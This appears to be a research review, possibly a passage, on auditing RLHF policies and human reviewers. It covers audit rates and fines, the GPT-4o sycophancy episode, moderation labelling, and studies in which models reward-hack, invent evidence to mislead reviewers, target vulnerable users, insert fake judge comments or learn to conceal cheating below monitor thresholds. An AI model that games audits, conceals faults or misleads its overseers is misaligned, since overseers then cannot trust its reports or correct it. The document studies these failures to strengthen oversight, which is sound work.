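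Neither reward model can check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers than to honest uncertainty, so its policies made up details. The Llama model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and its policies typically explained how to look an answer up without giving it. An auditor who tested only for made-up details would have concluded that the Llama reward model had nearly solved the problem.

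A third fault, agreeing with a user who suggested a wrong answer, barely changed during training. The starting models often did this, and neither reward model penalised or rewarded it. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies learn to make the errors a reward model rewards and keep those it merely fails to penalise.

A single accuracy figure would not have revealed any of this. An audit is more informative if it compares scores for versions of an answer that differ in one habit. For example, stripping the formatting from the answers of the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model showed that formatting accounted for 35% of the rent that training had added.

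### The same expected fine at two audit rates

For the audit experiments, the team trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model. An answer that escapes an audit earns its proxy score. An audited answer earns

true score − F × max(0, rent − tolerance)

where F is the fine per point of rent above the tolerance. The researchers set the tolerance at a level that a tenth of the starting models' answers exceeded.

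Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2.0 and a true score of 1.0, and the tolerance is 0.3. Its rent is 1.0, which is 0.7 above the tolerance.

| | 2% audit rate, F = 50 | 20% audit rate, F = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if audited | 1.0 − 35 = −34 | 1.0 − 3.5 = −2.5 |
| Expected fine | 0.02 × 35 = 0.7 | 0.20 × 3.5 = 0.7 |
| Average reward | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Average reward if the answer cut its rent to 0.3 | 1.294 | 1.24 |

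In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, the two policies should deter equally because the expected fine is the same. The experiment tested this with three runs at each of three audit rates. Two language models from another family compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

| Audits | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate over the starting model | Capture index |
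|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Every answer, no fine | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

When random audits had the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Rare audits with large fines halved the capture index by lowering the policy's proxy score, but they hardly improved its answers.

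Noise in the training updates probably explains part of the difference. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other seven answers to the same prompt. Suppose all eight answers match the example above and the auditor checks one. With the severe fine, that answer gets an advantage of −36, and the other seven get +5.1 each, although they are just as bad. With the mild fine, the advantages are −4.5 and +0.6. In the actual runs, the lowest advantage was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at the 20% rate and −1.3 without audits. A few fined answers therefore dominated the updates when audits were rare.

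The incentives also differed, even though the expected fines were equal. An audit replaces the proxy score with the true score, so frequent audits remove more rent even before any fine. In the last two rows of the worked example, cutting the answer's rent to the tolerance earns an extra 0.014 points at the 2% rate and 0.14 at the 20% rate. Wang and colleagues checked for this effect by running 5% audits without a fine, which raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with the fine. They conclude that deterrence caused most of the improvement. But they did not run 20% audits without a fine, where replacing scores would have mattered most.

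Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so a 20% audit rate required about 61,000 audits and a 2% rate about 6,100. A developer who can run only 6,100 audits cannot use the 20% rate but can lower the fine. The experiment did not test a smaller fine at the 2% rate, so it does not show how best to use a small number of audits.

Human auditors would struggle to apply this formula because they would have to score each answer on the reward model's scale. Auditors who could only pass or fail an answer would need a fixed penalty, like the one Li and colleagues used for caught hacks.

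### Did the policy learn where the audits fell?

In the targeted audits, the Qwen and Llama reward models both scored every answer, and the auditor checked any answer whose Qwen score exceeded its Llama score by more than a fixed threshold. The team chose the threshold so that 5% of the starting model's answers would exceed it. Audited answers earn their true score minus any fine, so a policy can gain by keeping the gap between the two scores just below the threshold, where an answer keeps its full proxy score.

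Economists look for similar behaviour in tax data, since reported incomes can pile up at a point where the rules change. They fit a smooth curve to the incomes further from that point, use it to predict how many should lie near it, and count the excess. Wang and colleagues applied this method, called a bunching test, to the disagreement scores after step 100. Under targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than the curve predicted. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%.

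That is 1,037 answers where the curve predicts 1,000, compared with 1,001 under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but on this evidence the policy had at most begun to learn the rule.

The policy did not escape the audits. As training changed its answers, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the share of answers that triggered an audit rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, or from about 26 to 42 of the 512 answers per step. A team of human auditors with a fixed capacity would have fallen behind or had to raise the threshold during the run. Random audits stay within their budget however much the policy drifts.

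The study's abstract describes random audits as equally efficient per audit, but that depends on the random audit rate. Per thousand audits, random checks raised the win rate by 0.28 points at the 5% rate but only 0.08 at the 20% rate, while targeted checks raised it by 0.26. Targeted audits achieved a higher win rate than random audits at the 20% rate with less than half as many checks, so they were efficient in this experiment. They might do worse in longer training or with a more capable policy, which would have more opportunity to learn the rule. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first, as Li and colleagues did, is equally predictable.

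### What theory says about unpredictable audits

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a system that randomises its audits, on the grounds that an agent that games predictable audits is effectively unaudited. The targeted runs are a counterexample when the policy has not learned the audit rule, but the concern is reasonable when it has. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random checks with threshold-triggered ones.

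A developer can also favour suspicious cases without using a threshold at all. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study claimants who may lie to an agency that announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim. Their method makes the most tempting lies equally unprofitable by setting

audit probability = (value of the claim − u) / penalty

where u is the expected gain from lying. Suppose claims are worth 1 or 2, the penalties for false ones are 3 and 4, and the agency wants lying to earn only 0.5. It audits the smaller claims with probability 1/6 and the larger ones with probability 3/8. Claimants know these odds but have nothing to gain from switching between lies. Das and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, adjusting the odds after seeing the claims gives the agency no advantage. The same idea suggests raising the audit probability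 gradually as two reward models disagree more, which would leave no edge for a policy to stay below. Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

Random selection works only if the policy can't detect the draw before its output is final. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) analyses AI agents that might detect an audit under way from a visible notice or a slight delay. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks when it sees no sign of an audit and in 2.5% when it does. If audits cover a fifth of tasks, the true rate is 8.5%, but the audited rate is 2.5%. Auditing half the tasks lowers the true rate to 6.25%, but the audited rate is still 2.5%, with a narrower margin of error. Zhu and colleagues got GPT-4.1 mini to exploit a visible notice by planting an instruction to do so, but did not establish that models do this unprompted. If the sample is drawn after the output is final, the agent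 can't change that output in response to the audit.

Theory is less helpful on how large the fine should be. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves that someone who commits to random inspection can often keep cutting costs by inspecting less and raising the payment for inspected work, so no contract is best. This suggests using rare audits with very high stakes, but in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* such audits were the least effective of those with an equal expected fine. The results differ because the agents in the theory know the odds of an audit and weigh them correctly, whereas a policy in training learns only from the audits its answers happen to receive.

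Mistaken verdicts are another reason to prefer mild fines. If the true score of the answer in the worked example were 2.0 and the auditor wrongly gave it 1.0, the severe fine would still cut its reward to −34. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants who can fake their qualifications. In that model, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more frequent checks and milder penalties. Because checks also produce false accusations, the best level of checking in the model is the lowest level that deters faking.

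Heavy penalties can also weaken the auditor's motivation. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an auditor who earns a reward for each catch and pays a cost for each check. At the balance point of the game,

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / loss if caught

If the gain from misbehaving is 0.3 and the penalty for getting caught is 1, the auditor checks 30% of answers. Tripling the penalty cuts the audit rate to 10% but leaves misbehaviour as common as before, because its frequency depends only on the auditor's own gains and losses. Economists call this the paradox of penalties.

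Training may not reach that balance point, and Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. But a similar decline in checking occurred in one of their own training runs, which used fixed rewards. As one model got better at writing code, the model checking it almost stopped raising objections and missed bugs. They propose sending a random share of unflagged answers to a separate judge, without revealing which were selected until the answer and the auditor's decision are both final. The auditor could then lose reward for failing to flag a bad answer.

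### Keeping some verdicts out of training

Once verdicts affect the reward, the auditor's score can rise either because the model improves or because it exploits the auditor's mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore judged the audited runs by the separate models' preferences rather than by the true score. The two measures sometimes disagreed. For example, targeted audits left the true score at 1.67, the same as without audits, but raised the win rate by 6.5 points. No people checked which measure was more accurate.

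*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a penalty can teach a policy to hide a fault. Suppose a task is impossible, an undetected cheat earns 1 point, and concealing a cheat subtracts 0.1 points. The monitor used in training catches 90% of open cheats and 30% of concealed ones. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

| Rule in training | Cheat openly | Cheat and conceal it | Give up |
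|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A caught cheat loses its reward | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| It also pays a fine of 1 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| It also pays a fine of 3 | −2.6 | −0.3 | 0 |

Before the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward, and the monitor flags 90% of attempts. Taking away the reward makes concealment the best choice, and the flag rate falls to 30% although the policy still cheats every time. The developer could easily mistake this drop for success. A fine of 1 widens concealment's lead over open cheating from 0.5 to 1.1 points. Giving up becomes the better choice only when the fine is above 2, and the developer can't calculate that threshold without knowing how many concealed cheats the monitor misses.

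Hochberg finds two remedies that need not favour concealment. The developer can repair the flaw that rewards cheating, or reward the policy for correctly reporting that a task is impossible and check some of those reports. To test whether a fix has worked, Hochberg recommends an independent monitor that is not used in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep. Choosing the version with the fewest flags also favours versions that are good at avoiding flags.

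Some developers already keep certain checks out of the reward. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does not change an output's training reward when a misalignment monitor flags it, because penalising flagged outputs could teach its models to hide the behaviour. This keeps the monitors useful for measuring misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour is still rewarded.

With human audits, a developer can split the verdicts at random when drawing the sample, for example by using four-fifths in training and holding out the rest. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the held-out sample also needs independent draws and valid human labels. The developer should not use the held-out verdicts to set fines or decide when to stop training, since either would let them influence the policy. After the run, the developer can add them to the reward model's training data and draw a new held-out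 sample for the next run.

Different auditors, or the usual ones with more time and better tools, should judge the held-out outputs. Otherwise, the usual auditors would probably pass any wrong answers that the policy has learned to make convincing.

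## Human reviewers who are persuaded by wrong answers

Human verdicts can be wrong, though most experiments on spending an audit budget treat them as correct. A policy can learn to win approval without improving. This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

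OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report an experiment separating their effects.

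Adding a new signal can weaken an old one's influence even if the old signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If the ratings signal is added with weight w, the honest answer leads by 0.4 − 0.8w. It leads by 0.2 points when w is 0.25 and trails by 0.2 when w is 0.75.

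Offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Such a test is easy to define. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for example, measures how often a model agrees when the prompt implies a false belief. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in these trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trials partly repeated the signal that the model had just been trained to increase.

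Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good metrics and released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

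### User ratings and trained audits

A thumbs-up differs from an audit because the user chooses whether to rate the answer, applies a personal standard instead of a trained reviewer's written criteria, and often responds before acting on the advice. Ratings can still reveal problems, but they are selective labels and measure whether an answer pleased someone more directly than whether it was right.

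Meta compared the two kinds of feedback in a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each giving a different weight to the predicted hearts.

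| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' comparisons. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

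The reward model predicted users' behavior well. Across ten earlier chat models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. Checking it against more hearts would probably have confirmed that it was working well. The drop in helpfulness showed up only when responses were judged by the annotators' standard.

User feedback can also reward behaviour that most users never see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A random audit of 300 conversations would include only about six with vulnerable users.

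### What 45 reviewers accepted

Recruited reviewers with a clear task can be misled too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two 7-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date. One answered two-option questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

For the reading task, the team hired 35 experienced readers and gave them the passage and three minutes per question. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

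The reading model was trained against either a general reward model, trained on public votes on chatbot answers, or a task-specific one, trained on human evaluations of arguments like those in the experiment. For programming, the proxy reward was based on the two easiest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
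|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise is not due to a change in which questions it failed.

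After training, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong but passed 58.3%.

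The reviewers put in no less effort after the model was trained. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained the reading model. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

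Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and prompted the policy to reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored only the missing information problem, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or its prompt.

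Wen's team defended the design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates reviewers who have no time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, but a developer would normally avoid training a policy on questions it can't answer, and the original paper did not mention that the passages were shortened.

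The 2024 figures therefore probably overstate how much ordinary training would teach a model to mislead reviewers, but they are still useful evidence that people can accept many more wrong answers once a model has learned to argue well. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues doubted that this explained most of the effect in programming. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that user feedback has already led deployed systems to do so.

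### Why more verdicts of the same kind don't help

If reviewers tend to believe answers with invented statistics, a reward model that predicts their verdicts accurately has to give those answers higher scores. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer should lead by

log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points

Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 would typically reduce the sampling error in the measured preference from about 5 percentage points to about 0.5. The extra labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong ranking. Training the policy then amplifies the preference. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.1, the best policy under that reward produces the wrong one 98% of the time. The same problem affected OpenAI's early summarisation models,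 whose labellers rewarded copying.

Asking several people about each case helps only if they make different mistakes and are right more than half the time. If three reviewers each have an independent 70% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority will accept it 78% of the time.

Reviewers' inconsistencies do not always cancel out either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that inconsistent annotators in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority decision on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

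### More time, tools and reference answers

To give better verdicts, reviewers need information that the policy's argument can't distort. The reference answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit, and the programming task had an average of 34 tests per problem. After training on these references instead of the usual proxies, the models were more accurate and misled reviewers much less often when a model's answer was wrong.

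This supports using reference answers where they exist, but it does not show how much extra time would help, because the experiment did not vary the time limits. The summary-checking experiment that Casper and colleagues cite suggests that time alone may not be enough. The programming students could run the code, which is a useful check, but the trained model's programs often passed the tests the students thought to write.

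In a controlled study, *ExCritique* (2026) compared an interactive visual tool for examining AI-written explanations with a simpler one. Participants identified more problematic examples with the visual tool, even in a short timed task. Such a tool could help auditors find cases to investigate, though they would still have to judge each one correctly.

### AI critiques and debate

A second AI model can point out errors that a reviewer would miss, but the reviewer then has to decide whether its criticism is right. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on this by planting errors in some of the outputs of an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At these rates, if one output in ten were wrong, experts would object to about 13 of every 100 outputs, and only about four of those objections would be justified.

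Giving reviewers the same critique may also make their mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but a developer could test for this effect by having some reviewers give a verdict before they see any AI comments.

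Debate gives the critic an incentive to find faults. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both as a solver, which wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and as a critic, which argued that those solutions were wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

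Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic to debate the solver, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up much better. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy was the larger benefit, because a developer without reference answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

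The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 50–150 words. Even then, it raised trivial objections despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable and brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the standard judge.

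No people judged these debates, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a version with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments involved 507 participants and covered unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In one experiment, each participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and judged the disputed claim alone, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

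Relying on a single adviser was also risky in earlier experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate.

In Carro and colleagues' study, people judging alone were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. Majority voting raised accuracy further, from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and group discussion added nothing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

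These debaters had not trained against their judges. Kenton's experiment shows that training can teach a critic to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so debate might help people less once debaters learn what persuades them.

### Waiting for the outcome

Another approach is to ask reviewers for a verdict after they have seen the results of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. If a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, the assistant could earn a good rating by falsely claiming that one had it. The team trained one assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase had revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. The later ratings are harder to inflate with false claims because the customer has already found out whether the product has the features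 they need.

A larger Llama model supplied the ratings for training. The researchers then tested the finished assistants with 200 people, who rated the service twice and could return what they had bought.

| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
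| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A user trial based on immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two assistants, because people noticed the difference only when they learned what they had bought.

Outcomes in the shop are unusually easy to simulate because each product either has the required feature or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the result may take years to appear, and a simulation would have to rely on a guess about what would have happened if they had stayed.

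## Wrong verdicts in content moderation and spam filtering

Reviewers can be wrong even when no model is trying to win their approval. They misread rules, change their minds about what a rule means, disagree for good reasons and occasionally lie. Content moderation and spam filtering teams have dealt with this for years, because their classifiers constantly learn from human decisions.

### How OpenAI chose cases to label

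*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier. It scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most severe forms of the first three. The main difficulty was that some violations are very rare. Only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so a reviewer would have to read about 6,000 random prompts to find one.

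The team therefore drew a large random sample of real traffic, scored it with the latest classifier, and picked cases for labelling in three ways:

- at random, so that part of the data would resemble real traffic
- at random from the cases that scored above a threshold in some category, which were likely violations
- from the cases with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

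To increase variety, the team then grouped the chosen cases by certain metadata and reweighted each group by the square root of its size. A group 100 times as large as another would get only about ten times the weight.

The team compared this method with random selection by training one classifier with each. Both classifiers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and, in each of three rounds, gained about 2,000 cases chosen from 500,000 production samples.

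| Share of chosen cases containing | Random selection | Targeted selection |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

A randomly selected batch of 2,000 would contain fewer than one hateful threat on average, while a targeted batch would contain about 13. The classifier trained on targeted cases improved more in every category. The 40% figure doesn't measure how common violations are in real traffic, because only selected cases were labeled.

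A classifier can also learn a false pattern from correct labels if the examples are lopsided. An early version sometimes treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful in itself, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The team added harmless and hateful sentences from the same templates so that the classifier had to learn from the whole sentence instead of the name of a group.

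### Checking the people who label

Vague instructions made annotators rely on their own judgment, and their inconsistent labels made the classifier harder to train. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to review borderline cases and cases where outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed. It then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

The auditors also checked finished labels. For each category, they reviewed ten random cases that annotators had labelled undesired, which exposed false alarms, and ten that the classifier rated more likely than not to be undesired, which exposed missed violations. Separate scores for each category showed where annotators needed retraining. Overall agreement was a poor measure because an annotator who marked everything harmless would have been right on about 97% of random cases.

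Ten cases give only a rough estimate. If auditors confirm eight of ten labels, the true share of correct labels could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The check also doesn't catch violations that both the annotator and the classifier missed, since those belong to neither group.

To find mistakes already in the training data, the team split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each to score the other half. The team flagged every label that the classifier disagreed with. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged labels, and if more than 30% were wrong, annotators relabelled the whole flagged set. This works well for occasional slips, but if annotators consistently misread a rule, both classifiers learn the misreading and agree with the wrong labels.

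### When most corrections are wrong

A disagreement between a reviewer and a proxy may be the fault of either. Suppose the proxy is wrong on 2% of cases and a reviewer is wrong on 5%, independently, and every verdict is either pass or fail. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

proxy right, reviewer wrong: 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of cases

proxy wrong, reviewer right: 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% of cases

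The reviewer is therefore wrong in about 72% (4.9/6.8) of the disagreements. Accepting every correction would raise the error rate from 2% to 5%.

If two independent reviewers must both disagree with the proxy before a correction counts, wrong corrections fall to 0.98 × 0.05² = 0.245% of cases and correct ones to 0.02 × 0.95² = 1.805%. About 12% of corrections are then wrong. The benefit depends on the reviewers making different mistakes, as the table shows for 10,000 cases.

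| Who must disagree with the proxy | Right corrections | Wrong corrections | Share wrong | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 190 | 490 | 72% | 5.0% |
| Two independent reviewers | 181 | 25 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Two reviewers who share half their mistakes | 185 | 245 | 57% | 2.6% |
| Two reviewers who share all their mistakes | 190 | 490 | 72% | 5.0% |

When reviewers share half their mistakes, the corrected labels are worse than the proxy's original ones. In this example, the two sets of labels are equally accurate when the second reviewer repeats 37.5% of the first one's mistakes. Reviewers can easily share that many if they work from the same unclear guideline or see each other's verdicts. Adding a third reviewer with the same guideline would help little, and the same limit applies to Netflix's majority verdicts. A reviewer who has different information, or an expert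 who can question the guideline, is more likely to catch a shared mistake.

Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the proxy, especially if it learned from their labels. When they do, there is no disagreement to investigate, so the error remains.

The 72% figure applies to a proxy that is more accurate than its reviewer. If the proxy were wrong on 40% of a group of borderline cases and the reviewer were still wrong on 5%, the reviewer would be wrong in only about 7% of their disagreements. A single review can be enough where the proxy is weak, but corrections to an accurate proxy need a second review.

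### What has changed since 2022

OpenAI trained its first moderation classifier on labelled examples, without giving it the written rules. Its newer internal tool, Safety Reasoner, takes the policy as input along with the content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced open-weight models built on the same approach, explains that the company first trained the tool by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. Staff can now change a rule by editing the policy text, which is faster than retraining a classifier. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers like those of 2022 still select the content that the slower tool should review.

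Human labels remain important for training and testing these systems. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for several policies at once. Safety Reasoner did so in 52.2% of cases and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b in 46.3%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

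Another approach is to keep the corrections in a searchable library. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier at Meta that looks up the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones before it decides. The team added 1,691 examples from two outside datasets to the library without retraining the model. On test cases from one of those datasets, the classifier's score for separating safe from unsafe prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A wrong verdict would take effect just as quickly as a correct one, though a developer could remove it by deleting one entry.

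Pinterest has made targeted selection suitable for measurement as well as training. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a daily sample that favours widely viewed and risky posts. The company records each post's chance of selection so that it can weight the results. Favouring risky posts yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of it.

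Rare violations cause the same problem for this labeller as accurate proxies cause for reviewers. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of views of acceptable ones. In a million views, it would correctly flag up to 1,000 and wrongly flag about 999. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until it has relabelled the sample and experts have checked the posts that contributed most.

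Meta is moving more of its enforcement from people to AI. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta promises to deploy a system only after comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers and finding that it consistently beats existing methods. In November, Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems often removed acceptable posts and handled nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, as Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be true, since a good average can hide poor results in some languages.

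People at Meta still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Those appeals are a useful source of corrections, but they come from users who think Meta was too strict, so they rarely reveal bad posts that Meta left up.

### One decision, reused automatically

Some products apply a reviewer's decision without a second review. Alibaba Cloud's *Review machine-assisted moderation results*, a help page updated in March 2026, describes a moderation service that marks content as "pass", "review" or "block" and lets a person overrule the result. The service applies the person's decision whenever the same content appears again, and for images it also updates the results for similar ones. It adds reviewed images and text, but not videos, to a library of samples that it uses in later moderation.

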